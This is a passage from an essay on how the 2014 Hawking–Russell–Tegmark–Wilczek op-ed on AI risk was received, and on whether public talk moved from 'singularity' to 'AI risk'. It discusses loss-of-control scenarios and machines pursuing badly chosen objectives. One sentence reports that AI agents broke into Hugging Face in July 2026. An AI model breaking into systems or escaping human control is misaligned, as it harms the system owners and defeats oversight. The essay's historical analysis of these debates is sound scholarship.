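The sharpest criticism came from a reader who agreed with the article's conclusion but found little argument in it, and doubted it would have changed their mind if they had not already been concerned. Someone else replied that it was simply an argument from authority, and asked what more anyone could do in six paragraphs for an audience that knew so little of the background. That reply is too generous, because the article could have explained in a few sentences why a machine might pursue the wrong goal.

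One participant also noticed the authors' undisclosed ties to the Future of Life Institute. Others debated whether a friendly AI could protect humanity from the aliens in the joke, perhaps by threatening to use up the solar system's energy before they arrived.

### What can a physicist vouch for?

Leonard wrote in Salon that runaway AI is one of the oldest ideas in science fiction, and that interest in this warning "stems entirely" from the fact that it came from Hawking. He asked sarcastically whether understanding black holes qualifies a man to predict that we'll all end up plugged into the Matrix.

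The argument's first premise, that no physical law stops matter from computing better than a brain does, is a claim about physics. Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek were as well qualified as anyone to make it, and AI researchers would have had little to add on this point. Tegmark later gave his reasons in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work*. He argued that people are blobs of quarks and electrons that happen to process information well, and that it would take hubris to think no other arrangement could do it better.

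As a cosmologist, Tegmark has no special authority on how engineers solve problems. He said the next question is how long people will take to find a better arrangement of particles than the human brain. He thought many people overestimate the time because they assume engineers must first understand human intelligence, which he compared to assuming that nobody could cross the Atlantic without a mechanical bird. The comparison is a good one, and Will Caster's scanned brain looks more like a mechanical bird than an airliner.

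Leonardo Impett makes a broader complaint about physicists in a New Left Review essay on *Life 3.0*, Tegmark's 2017 book about AI. He says popularisers of science are nearly always physicists, usually cosmologists, and places Tegmark in a line from Carl Sagan through Hawking and Martin Rees to Neil deGrasse Tyson. He says the people concerned with AI safety largely follow the same pattern, with some rich industrialists among them. AI researchers have joined them, but Impett rejects the idea that the movement "emerged organically among concerned engineers" in machine-learning laboratories.

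This is mostly fair as history, since Good, Vinge, Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not come from such laboratories. But it has no bearing on whether they were right, because outsiders sometimes notice what insiders have reasons to ignore. Impett argues more convincingly that Tegmark treats the laws of physics as the only limits worth discussing and dismisses the practical difficulty of building the machine. The op-ed does the same when it moves, in two sentences, from what particles could do to an "explosive transition".

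Impett also questions Tegmark's claim that intelligence needs no body, only an internet connection. Tegmark bases this on Alan Turing's finding that any sufficiently general computer can carry out the same computations as any other, given enough time and memory. Impett replies that nobody disputes Turing, but that many AI researchers would doubt whether a machine could learn about the world by reading Wikipedia and Twitter, without ever touching anything. That doubt was reasonable at the time, but language models trained mainly on text have since learned far more about the world than it would suggest. They still write about physical tasks, such as kitchen work, much better than robots perform them.

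Russell's signature matters for the parts of the argument that physicists can't vouch for. He knew how AI systems worked and what his colleagues were and weren't studying, so his opinion on how hard control would be, and how few people were working on it, was informed in a way that Hawking's could not be. His signature shows that someone who understands the subject could hold the op-ed's view, which answers the charge that it is only science fiction, but readers could not tell from it how many of his colleagues agreed. Most of the AI researchers whom Eric Horvitz had gathered in 2008 and 2009 doubted that machines would escape human control.

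By crediting Hawking alone, reporters not only slighted his co-authors but also left out Russell, the one author whose expertise covered most of the argument. This made the op-ed easier to criticize. Three years later, in an interview that a blogger reposted as *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017), the Australian roboticist Rodney Brooks said that people who call AI an existential threat, such as Hawking and Rees, typically don't work in AI. He was right about Hawking and Rees, but Russell is an AI researcher.

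Expertise may not help much in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Brooks had pointed to a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 such predictions made since 1950. They found no difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts, and both groups tended to put the date 15 to 25 years after the time of writing.

The public was badly placed to judge any of this. David Reid, who taught computer science at Liverpool Hope University, made the point in *Professor Hawking's Second Singularity*, his response to a later warning that Hawking gave the BBC that December. Reid complained of "lots of opinion about AI and very little knowledge" of what it involves. Schools in Britain did not teach the subject, and universities hardly did. People who can't assess an argument have to rely on the reputation of whoever makes it, and Hawking's was enormous.

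### Chopra's reply

Deepak Chopra, the American doctor and author of bestselling books on spirituality, wrote one of the few published replies that engage with the op-ed's reasoning. In his column, which Beliefnet carries, he correctly describes the authors as three physicists and a computer scientist, a detail many reporters got wrong. He admits that he smiled through most of the article, and that this is exactly the complacency the authors were worried about.

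Chopra's target is the sentence about particles. He thinks that no machine is intelligent or ever will be, and he finds four assumptions packed into the claim that matter could out-compute a brain:

- the brain is what makes people intelligent;
- thinking is the same as computation;
- thoughts can break down into bits of information;
- a computer with as many bits as a brain can compete with a human mind on equal terms.

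His objection to the first is that nobody has explained how the mind relates to the brain. Mental activity runs parallel to neural activity, he says, but a piano also has all the notes in a Mozart symphony, and it took a mind to compose one. This problem is real, but it is mainly the problem of why brain activity comes with conscious experience. It is much less mysterious that the brain does the reasoning, because a stroke in the right place can take away a person's ability to speak or do arithmetic, while damage to a piano would not have made Mozart worse at composing.

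Chopra responds to the second assumption with the example of a ten-year-old who refuses to go to bed or to eat a sandwich with the crusts on. He says that will, desire and caprice are not products of computation. He doesn't show this, and says only that nobody has shown the opposite. More importantly, the op-ed's argument doesn't depend on a computer having a child's inner life, because a machine could outsmart financial markets without a child's desires.

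Chopra's third objection is that people grasp the whole meaning of a phrase at once instead of assembling it from pieces. "I love you", for example, may be sincere, sarcastic or a code phrase between spies. He rejects the reply that a computer could turn these connotations into more bits, but engineers later did roughly that. A language model represents every word as a long list of numbers, adjusts those numbers according to the words around it, and can usually tell a sarcastic "I love you" from a sincere one. The computation therefore doesn't fail where Chopra predicted it would, though this doesn't settle whether the model understands love.

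The op-ed does not make the fourth claim. It discusses how particles are organised, which is different from how much memory a machine has. A warehouse full of blank hard drives, for example, has plenty of capacity but no intelligence.

Near the end, Chopra concedes that bad intentions and careless control might one day make supercomputers "act as if they are independent". He treats the "as if" as a large qualification, but it makes no difference to whether people could switch the machine off.

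Leonard's objections in Salon were more practical. He doubted that AI had the "increasingly mature theoretical foundation" the op-ed claimed. He argued that Google's cars owed their success largely to cheap sensors and fast data processing, and that AI was hardly closer to real intelligence than twenty years before. In his view, people had only become better at using brute force and "big data-enabled pattern matching". This was quite a perceptive description of AI in 2014, but he didn't foresee how much brute force and pattern matching could achieve. The language models of the 2020s came from applying much more of both. He added that the machines were "still just doing what they're told to do". That is less comforting than it sounds, because in Russell's version of the danger a machine causes harm by doing what someone told it to.

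### AI researchers answer the wider alarm

Most AI researchers who objected in public were responding to later warnings by Elon Musk and Hawking rather than to the op-ed. Musk began to warn about AI during the summer and autumn of 2014, and in December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. The researchers often treated the two men as a pair.

Brooks was among the first to respond, publishing *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) on Robohub in November. He had co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and was then running Rethink Robotics. He doesn't mention the op-ed, and addresses "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". He tells them to relax because, he argues, nobody will build malevolent AI in the next few hundred years.

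Brooks argues that a malevolent machine would need an intention to do harm and a good understanding of human beings, and that the learning systems of 2014 had neither. They could sort pictures of cats from other pictures, but had no concept of what a cat is, or of cats being more like dogs than salamanders. The Roomba, which he thought was perhaps the most purposeful robot in the world, circles over a dirty patch until its sensors stop picking up the sound of grit. It has no concept of people or of the dirt coming from them.

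Brooks didn't think faster computers would solve this. Winged aircraft had existed for more than a century before anyone got one to land on a branch, and a better mathematical understanding of stalling made that possible. He also called equating brains with computation an intellectual shortcut. Early computer scientists borrowed their models from brains, and people later began to think of brains as computers. He would take brain simulation more seriously once somebody had simulated all the behaviour of a simple worm. On this point he is surprisingly close to Chopra, although Chopra is certain and Brooks says only "maybe, but perhaps not".

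The main problem with Brooks's argument is that it is about malevolence, and a machine with a badly chosen objective could cause harm without being malevolent. However, he has a point against the op-ed's list of powers, because a machine that could "out-manipulate" human leaders would need to understand people very well.

Brooks also undermines his own forecast. He cites Armstrong and Sotala to show that everybody who predicts human-level AI is guessing, then guesses that it will take centuries and that, with spectacular luck, people might have AI with "the intentionality of a lizard" in thirty years. Twelve years later, any current chatbot can explain that a cat resembles a dog more than a salamander, and the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 pursued a goal through many steps, more persistently than a lizard usually does. Brooks has been more accurate about robots. In November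 2026, Robohub reported that the AI100 study still listed embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, among the great open challenges.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied the following month to remarks by Musk and Hawking that both came after the op-ed. In *Time to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014) he does mention *Transcendence*, but only as an example of fearmongering at the box office. He thinks the alarm rests on one error, which is that it "equates intelligence with autonomy" and so assumes that a clever computer will form goals of its own. The heading adds that Watson doesn't know it won *Jeopardy!*

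Etzioni was right that intelligence and autonomy are different. A chess program can beat every human player but will never start a game unless somebody asks it to. The distinction is reassuring only as long as developers keep the two apart, and they have had strong commercial reasons to combine them. By 2026 the leading companies were competing to sell agents that work for hours without supervision.

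In 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He meant that the problem might arise one day but wasn't worth spending time on now. In later years, Russell replied by extending the analogy, saying that people were already putting enormous resources into moving everybody to Mars and had given almost no thought to what they would breathe when they got there.

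Hawking's interview with the BBC drew its own replies, not all of them hostile. In The Conversation's *Is Stephen Hawking right?*, an academic was glad that somebody so "high profile, able and credible" had raised the issue. In *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Mark Bishop called Hawking both right and wrong, and denied that people would ever become "silicon slaves". In *Don't fear artificial intelligence*, Kurzweil reminded Hawking and Musk that AI would not be the first existential threat humanity had faced.

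The reply with the most institutional weight came from Tom Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Eric Horvitz, a former president. They first set out their position in January 2015, while the association was meeting in Texas. *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) places doomsday scenarios nearer to science fiction than to science, which is close to what the op-ed's opening sentences warn against. Their October article in Communications of the ACM, a leading journal for computing professionals, was titled *Rise of Concerns About AI* and responded to "several luminaries" without singling out the op-ed.

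They named five kinds of risk, which WinBuzzer listed in its report on the article:

- **Bugs** are ordinary programming errors, which become more serious when the software drives a car or helps to treat a patient.
- **Cybersecurity** covers attacks on AI systems by people who want to misuse them.
- **The "Sorcerer's Apprentice"** is a machine that does literally what someone told it to do and not what the person meant, like the enchanted broom that floods the house.
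- **Shared autonomy** is the difficulty of passing control back and forth between a person and a machine, for example when a self-driving car suddenly needs its driver.
- **Socioeconomic impacts** include lost jobs and widening inequality.

The third of these is a smaller-scale version of Russell's problem of the badly chosen objective. Dietterich and Horvitz also wanted computer scientists to keep studying how people might lose control of intelligent machines. Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns, and here's what researchers are doing* quotes them as judging that risk "very small and far in the future". These two leading figures in the field therefore agreed with what the op-ed had asked for, although some of the press presented them as reassuring voices. They disagreed with the op-ed about how likely a catastrophe was.

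Dietterich and Horvitz fitted neither side of the debate as the headlines presented it. Motherboard set Musk and Hawking against Brooks, and called Brooks's post an "internet suplex", after the wrestling throw. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of Nick Bostrom, observed that because the argument had taken place on blogs and in the popular press, both sides "appeared in caricature", with headlines that promised either doom or a reprieve from it. Journalists had presented a request for research as a prophecy, and now had a use for sceptics who would deny it.

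Horvitz has since moved closer to the worried side, as a co-author of the September 2026 paper on a possible intelligence explosion.

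## Whether public language moved from the singularity to AI risk

In a simplified history of public talk about superhuman AI, the main word until about 2014 was "singularity", and people who used it were predicting a transformation that they looked forward to or dreaded. After *Transcendence*, the op-ed and a series of warnings from famous men, the subject became "AI risk", a hazard that people ought to study and reduce. This report calls that supposed change the **handoff**.

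### What would count as a handoff

The claim is easier to test if it is split into three changes. First, writers would use "singularity" less and terms such as "AI risk", "existential risk" and "loss of control" more. Second, they would treat superhuman AI as a hazard, asking how it could go wrong rather than when it will arrive and what life will be like afterwards. Third, they would propose precautions rather than only ask readers to believe a forecast.

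These changes needn't happen together. Vinge had listed human extinction among the singularity's possible outcomes, so a writer could treat superhuman AI as a hazard and still use the word "singularity."

A shift from the singularity to AI risk also requires talk of the singularity to have declined while talk of AI risk grew. The change must have happened around 2014, when the film and the op-ed appeared, so one that was complete by 2009 or began in 2018 would not count.

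### The same argument, fifteen months apart

The closest available comparison is between two pieces by Tegmark. In January 2014, the Huffington Post ran his article "Humanity in Jeopardy", in which he wanted 1% of GDP to go towards studying the singularity. He had made the same request a year earlier in "Life As We Know It", his answer to Edge's 2013 question about what people should worry about. Both pieces contain the sentence about physical law and particles that he and his co-authors reused in the April op-ed.

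The op-ed shares much more than that sentence with the essay. In the essay, Tegmark credits Good with the idea of self-improving machines and Vinge with the name "singularity". He then says that whoever or whatever controls the technology would outsmart financial markets, out-invent researchers and out-manipulate leaders, and that a singularity might be the best or worst event in the history of life. The op-ed makes the same points in the same order, with small changes. Its long-range part is therefore largely a condensed version of the essay, which strengthens the guess that Tegmark drafted it. Because the argument stayed the same, the changes in the vocabulary around it are informative.

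| | Tegmark's essay for Edge, 2013 | Body of the op-ed, April 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate length | 1,000 words | 500 words |
| "Singularity" | 3 | 1 |
| "AI" or "AIs" | 3 | 6 |
| "Risk" or "risks" | 0 | 4, one of them in an institute's name |
| "Superhuman intelligence" | 2 | 1 |
| "Superintelligent", with or without a hyphen | 1 | 0 |
| "Merge", "merging" or "merger" | 4 | 0 |
| "Kurzweil" | 1 | 0 |
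| What people should do | Spend at least 1% of GDP on the issue | Ask themselves what they can do now |

The word "singularity" appears three times in the essay and once in the op-ed, which is half as long. Adjusted for length, the word is about two-thirds as common in the op-ed, a modest drop that one more mention there would have reversed.

The use of the word "singularity" in the two pieces is better evidence. In the essay, Tegmark asks whether there will be a singularity within our lifetime, and the money is for the singularity. In the op-ed, the word appears only as a borrowed name in quotation marks, and the argument would work without it. "AI" replaces it as the ordinary name for the subject. "Risk", which Tegmark did not use in the essay, appears in the op-ed's best-known sentence and again in its last. The op-ed also drops Kurzweil and the talk of people merging with machines.

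The word "superintelligent" appears in the headline of the HuffPost version but not in its text, which uses "highly intelligent machines" and "superhuman intelligence". The editors of The Independent replaced the headline, so people who read that version, the one that spread around the world, did not see the word.

Tegmark's view of what was at stake hardly changed. His essay warns of a hazard, and only its vocabulary belongs to the older singularity tradition. He compares future AIs to children who are cleverer than their parents. Parents can be proud of such a child, but not if the child is a mass murderer, so he thinks it matters a great deal whether the machines keep our values. He adds that people might accept a gradual change over thousands of years much more easily than an abrupt one. He says that merging with the machines would not guarantee safety and might feel "more like a hostile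 corporate takeover". He ends by saying that the thing to worry about is that nobody is worried.

The request, meanwhile, became vaguer. Tegmark had argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity would justify spending 1% of GDP, which for the United States was then about $170 billion a year, roughly ten times NASA's budget. On a simple calculation, that much spending is justified only if the singularity would destroy everything and the money would certainly prevent it. If the money only halved the danger, it would be worth spending at most 0.5% of GDP. Still, this was a definite proposal that a government could have accepted or refused. The op-ed has no budget in it, and a reader could agree with its last sentence and do nothing. If the shift from the singularity to AI risk was a move from prophecy to practical requests, the change between these two texts was in the opposite direction.

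The new vocabulary may reflect who signed the op-ed rather than a shift in public language. Russell came to the subject from AI research, where the natural question was what would happen if the field succeeded, and he could ask it without Vinge's word "singularity". Hawking was known partly for his theorems about gravitational singularities, the points where general relativity breaks down, so an article under his name about "the singularity" might have confused people.

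### The old word stays in use

Warner Bros. clearly thought "singularity" would sell tickets, so the film that supposedly marked the end of singularity talk also advertised the word. TheCelebrityCafe's *Teaser for 'Transcendence' with Johnny Depp released, with Depp explaining singularity* (2013) describes a teaser, released four months before the film, in which ones and zeros gradually form Depp's face while he explains the term in a voiceover. The studio then titled one of the trailers "Singularity". The reviewer at Locus suspected that Will Caster renames the singularity only for "denser members of the audience" who might not work out the film's title.

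The organisations close to the op-ed had not settled on a vocabulary either. CSER used "AI risk" in the title of its notice about the article. The Future of Life Institute held its launch event, subtitled "Benefits and Risks", on 24 May, five weeks after the op-ed. The institute's notice for the event, *The Future of Technology* (2014), reused the op-ed's closing phrase about reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks. It listed Wilczek to speak on "near-term AI and autonomous weapons" and Jaan Tallinn on "long-term AI and singularity scenarios". So Tegmark's own institute was still using "singularity" for the long-term part of the subject, where "AI risk" should have replaced it if public language had shifted.

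When Hawking gave his warning to the BBC that December, other people supplied the word "singularity". Newspapers quoted his remarks about AI that would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate until it superseded humanity. Reid called this Hawking's "second singularity", the first being the gravitational one. He defined the technological singularity as the point where AI exceeds "human intellectual capacity and control", whereas Vinge had defined it by superhuman intellect and the failure of prediction. Adding "control" made the control problem part of the definition, so a reader who learned the word from Reid would have understood it as the name of a danger.

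Bishop, another computer scientist, separated AI risk from the singularity in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, though he still used the word "singularity" to name what he rejected. He took Hawking to be predicting a singularity and disagreed, arguing that no computer will ever have human understanding or consciousness. But he agreed that AI could threaten humanity's existence, because stupid machines can do enormous damage when nobody is supervising them. His comic example is a book about flies that reached more than $23 million on Amazon in 2011, because two automated sellers kept raising their prices in response to each other. His serious example is armed robots on the border between North and South Korea.

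Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford, went furthest in applying the old label to the new worriers. Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, published in spring 2015, describes a "Church of Singularitarians" with three dogmas:

- some form of artificial superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future;
- humanity runs a major risk of being dominated by it;
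- the current generation has a primary responsibility to prevent it or make sure that it is benign.

A few years earlier, most people would have taken "singularitarian" to mean an enthusiast who shared Kurzweil's hopes. Floridi's second and third dogmas describe the opposite temperament, and the singularitarians he names are Bill Gates, Hawking and Elon Musk. Someone who expected a singularity and welcomed it would fit his definition poorly.

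The label fits Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek imperfectly, because they said only that an explosive transition was possible. Floridi had anticipated this weaker claim. He thought it shrewd but empty to say that we would be in deep trouble if superintelligence appeared, since the same is true of the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse. The comparison is unfair, because large companies were trying to build more intelligent machines. He was more convincing when he said that logical possibility alone is a poor reason for alarm. In a later version of the essay, *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he treated belief in Good's intelligence explosion as a sign of belonging to the group, which left even less distinction between the singularity and AI risk.

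Floridi was mocking his opponents, so his label doesn't show how they described themselves. But scholars who weren't trying to mock anyone have found a similar overlap. Galanos, in *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, places the groups that argued over AI's dangers on a spectrum from "singularitarians" to "job-displacementarians".

The journalist Mark O'Connell comes closest to describing a shift from the singularity to AI risk in his own thinking. In *If Silicon Valley Types Are Scared of A.I., Should We Be?*, he writes that he could never embrace the Singularity, by which he meant people living on as pure information, merged with their machines. He was a pessimist, so the growing fear that AI might wipe people out suited him better.

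However, O'Connell's visit to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doesn't fit this division. Nate Soares, its new director, whose whole job was AI risk, told him that AI would probably kill him and everybody else, and that fewer than ten people in the world were working on safety full time. Soares also looked forward to running his own mind on something better than "this quantity of meat". He readily used the word "Singularity", which he defined as the point when something smarter than people exists and the future becomes hard to predict. This is almost the same as Vinge's definition.

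Magazine editors also kept the word "singularity". Discover's *The Singularity Might Redefine What It Means to Be Human and Machine* presents Nick Bostrom as a guide to the singularity. The short article explains AI alignment, the task of making a machine's goals agree with human values, and also mentions uploading minds and a supercharged humanity. Its print headline was "Embracing the Singularity".

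### Counting the coverage

Examples like these can show that the word "singularity" stayed in use, but not how common it was. That requires counts, and two studies have counted something close to what is needed to test for a shift from "singularity" to "AI risk".

The larger is *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), by Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who had chaired the 2008–09 panel on AI's long-term future. They started with more than three million New York Times articles published between January 1986 and May 2016 and extracted the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in all. They paid three online workers to read each paragraph, judge whether it was hopeful or gloomy about AI, and mark any specific hopes and concerns it expressed.

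One of the concerns was "loss of control", with Skynet, the rebellious computer network in the *Terminator* films, as an example. The share of AI articles expressing this fear had more than tripled since the 1980s, and their number had risen even faster because AI articles became far more common from late 2009. To check that the pattern was not peculiar to one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, where the trend looked similar.

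This is the best evidence for any part of the shift from the singularity to AI risk, but it rests on small numbers. The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year on average. Because the specific concerns were so rare, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if even one of the three workers had marked it. They tested this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI. It included every relevant paragraph that any worker had noticed, but about one in five of the paragraphs it included were not about military uses. Nobody knows whether the error rate for loss of control was the same. Such errors would not easily explain a threefold rise unless workers were more inclined to see loss of control in recent articles than in old ones.

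The study has two categories for talk of the singularity, but Fast and Horvitz don't mention a rise or fall in either when they describe the trends. One category covers a singularity that brings benefits such as immortality, and the other covers one in which humans "are replaced or killed".

They do report that hopeful talk of people merging with AI had grown. The category is broad, including robotic limbs for disabled people as well as transhumanism, but it was the closest to Kurzweil's programme of the trends they discussed. Optimistic articles about AI also outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one across the period. In 2015, New York Times readers were seeing more fear of losing control of AI than before, along with more discussion of almost every other aspect of AI.

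The categories also overlap. A worker reading about a superintelligence that escapes and kills everyone could reasonably tick both "loss of control" and the harmful singularity. If the same worries had only acquired a new name, the table of categories could not have shown it, because workers judged ideas rather than counting words.

Brigitte Nerlich, who studies the language of science at the University of Nottingham, searched the news database Nexis on 8 June 2023 for articles that mentioned "existential risk" together with AI (Nerlich 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*). She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005. The number began to rise noticeably around 2017, three years after the op-ed. About 200 of the articles were in British newspapers, starting in 2007.

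Nerlich's search found only British articles that contained the phrase "existential risk". In those articles, Kurzweil's name disappears after 2007, while Nick Bostrom's keeps appearing. Kurzweil no longer appeared in coverage that used the phrase, but he may have been as prominent as ever elsewhere. The search would have missed a long interview with him about living for ever, for example, if the reporter had not used those words. The pattern therefore doesn't establish that Bostrom had replaced him in public discussion seven years before the film and the op-ed.

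The search for "existential risk" has a similar quirk. Nerlich discusses the op-ed, but the phrase appears there only in the name of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Some of the early growth in the phrase's use may therefore reflect newspapers mentioning CSER, which had attracted attention since 2012, rather than a change in how reporters described AI. Nerlich also did not adjust for the overall growth in AI coverage, which by itself would have made most phrases connected with AI appear more often.

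A proper test would track "singularity" against "AI risk" in the same newspapers from month to month, and neither study does this. They do show several changes at different dates. AI coverage began to rise sharply in late 2009. The fear of losing control was more common by the mid-2010s than in the 1980s, though one of the articles Fast and Horvitz quote to illustrate it is a 2009 piece about the panel Horvitz had chaired. "Existential risk" became common from about 2017. Fast and Horvitz grouped their articles by year, so even a sharp jump in 2014 could not be dated to April rather than December.

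The better evidence for 2014 is what people noticed at the time. That December, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) described the media as "buzzing" with concern that AI might be an existential threat, and attributed this to recent comments by Musk and Hawking and to Bostrom's book. *Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) likewise starts its history of such warnings by prestigious people in 2014. Both sources are evidence that famous people changed what they said was at stake, but not that anyone had stopped saying "singularity".

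The specialists' vocabulary took much longer to reach the public. AI safety researchers had been using the term "alignment" for years when Nerlich, who studied public language about science professionally, began drafting her article in June 2023. She wrote that until then she had heard the word only in connection with car tyres. By the time she finished the article, she was seeing it everywhere.

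### The words in 2025 and 2026

The most striking recent change is in the language of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In February 2015, before he co-founded the company, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June 2025 he published the essay *The Gentle Singularity*, which opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

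An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, so Altman had gone back to the physics behind the metaphor. Most of the essay is a forecast. He expected systems that could work out new insights in 2026 and robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027, and he thought daily life would feel surprisingly normal throughout. By the first two tests, this is singularity talk that Kurzweil would recognise. But Altman also says that people must solve the alignment problem before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He still includes the hazard, but as a task on the way to a good future and no longer as the main subject.

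Musk moved in the same direction. In 2014 he compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and in January 2026 he posted that "we have entered the Singularity". By then both men were running companies that built the technology, and "singularity" is an attractive word for someone in that position. It makes the product sound momentous, and it makes the outcome sound like something happening to everyone rather than the work of particular companies. Both men may still have been sincere, since progress by 2025 had been fast enough that the word could simply have seemed to fit.

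People who wanted to slow the companies down used the word "superintelligence" instead. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, still led by Tegmark, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Russell signed. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably. The statement is about thirty words long and contains neither "singularity" nor "risk".

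In January 2014 Tegmark wanted a share of GDP for research, in April he and his co-authors wanted everyone to think about the problem, and eleven years later his institute wanted a ban. Only the change from the second request to the third fits the idea of a movement that learned to make firmer demands.

"Superintelligence" had meanwhile become the one word that both sides would use. A few months before the statement, Meta had named its AI division Superintelligence Labs, advertising the same thing that the signatories wanted to prohibit. The word suits both purposes because it describes only how capable a machine is, whereas "singularity" includes a prediction about history and "AI risk" a judgement that something might go wrong.

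Governments took up the word next. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee on each company's board, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). These are ordinary tools of corporate risk management. The accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court, so it falls far short of what the signatories of the 2025 statement asked for. But in 2014 no government had a document about controlling machines more intelligent than people, and the newspaper version of the op-ed did not use the word "superintelligence".

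### Whether a partial reversal undoes the handoff

Public language could have shifted from "the singularity" to "AI risk" even though "singularity" later came back into use.

But Reid, Bishop, Floridi, Soares and the editors of Discover all used the word "singularity" in years when it was supposedly fading, and nobody has published counts that show a decline. The main change in 2025 was in who used it. Earlier it had been a term of novelists, inventors and their critics. Now the head of the best-known AI company was using it, and he could do more than any of them to bring a singularity about.

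Someone who believes that public language moved from the singularity to AI risk could make a smaller claim. Between 2014 and 2023, people with influence over AI began to describe it publicly as a hazard, and they continued even after some of them returned to the word "singularity". Altman's essay mentions alignment, and the companies that signed the accord accepted, at least on paper, that outsiders should check what they build. On this view, talk of risk became respectable while talk of the singularity continued. Floridi had complained about this new respectability in 2015, when he wrote that testimonials from Gates, Hawking and Musk had managed "to transform a joke into a real concern".

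## What the op-ed caused and what would have happened anyway

The op-ed came out around the time people with influence over AI began to call it a hazard. It may have started that change, sped it up, or been an early sign of it with no effect of its own. The boldest claim comes from Tegmark (2017), who in *Life 3.0* credits the op-ed's spot at the top of the Huffington Post's front page with setting off "a wave of media coverage" about AI safety that lasted until the end of 2014. Near the end of the book, he says only that the op-ed "helped ignite the public debate".

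If the op-ed began the change, little should have been happening before April 2014, and people who joined afterwards should give it as their reason. If it sped the change up, at least one later event should depend on it, perhaps because it brought in a person or some money sooner. If it was only a sign of the change, the op-ed and the later events should have a common cause, and the newcomers should give other reasons for joining. Dates alone can't show whether the op-ed sped up the change or was only a sign of it, because it would come before the later events in both cases.

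| Date | Event | Known link to the op-ed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) begins at Cambridge | Three of the authors were on its advisory board by 2014 |
| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | The op-ed names it |
| October 2013 | James Barrat publishes *Our Final Invention* | None |
| January 2014 | Google buys DeepMind | Tegmark visits the company days later |
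| 15 March 2014 | The Future of Life Institute (FLI) holds its first meeting | The idea for the op-ed comes from this meeting |
| 19 April and 1 May 2014 | The two versions of the op-ed appear | |
| 24 May 2014 | FLI holds its launch event | Tegmark and Wilczek take part |
| 3 July 2014 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* comes out in Britain | None; it was already in press |
| August 2014 | Musk recommends Bostrom's book | None |
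| December 2014 | Hawking gives his BBC interview | Same speaker |
| January 2015 | Puerto Rico conference, open letter and Musk's $10 million | Tegmark and Russell help to organise the conference |

### What was already under way

The change had begun before the op-ed appeared in April 2014. CSER was already two years old. The Singularity Institute had sold its annual Singularity Summit and dropped "singularity" from its name more than a year before the film. Barrat, a documentary maker, had written a book for general readers about the danger that the op-ed covers in 500 words.

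Some of the people building AI were worried too. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had said in 2011 that he considered AI the greatest risk of the century. Google reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board when it bought the company for about $650 million. Tegmark visited DeepMind's London offices just after the sale, and writes that the visit gave him "a visceral feeling that success was a real possibility".

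The request for research was much older than the op-ed. The Conversation's article about Hawking's BBC interview quotes a 1967 warning by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Solomonoff didn't expect very intelligent machines soon, but wanted "a large number of intelligent humans" to think hard about the dangers before the machines arrived. He expected the arrival to be sudden, with perhaps a month between having no experience of such a machine and having one. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek asked for much the same thing 47 years later. Because the request was so old, its wording can't explain why people began to act on it in 2014 and 2015.

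Khatchadourian (2015), in *The Doomsday Invention*, his New Yorker profile of Nick Bostrom, gives a better explanation. He compares the sceptical conclusion of Eric Horvitz's panel, which met in 2009, with the much more receptive mood among researchers in Puerto Rico six years later. Between the two meetings, deep learning (neural networks with many layers) had begun to solve problems that researchers had been stuck on for decades. On a standard photo-recognition test, Google's network made errors 4.8% of the time, against about 5% for people. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio of MIT said that getting a machine to describe a picture would need another cycle of basic research lasting at least twenty years. A month later Google announced a system that could write captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top".

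Poggio replied that the system didn't understand what it saw. Still, researchers who had watched deep learning advance had a reason to take human-level AI more seriously, whether or not they read the op-ed. Deep learning is therefore the best candidate for a common cause of the op-ed and what came after it. It also influenced FLI directly. In *Transcript*, an interview published by Davey (2017), Tegmark says the people at FLI's first meeting thought AI deserved the most attention because there had been "such incredible progress".

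### The institute's first project

FLI did not grow out of the op-ed. The op-ed was FLI's first project.

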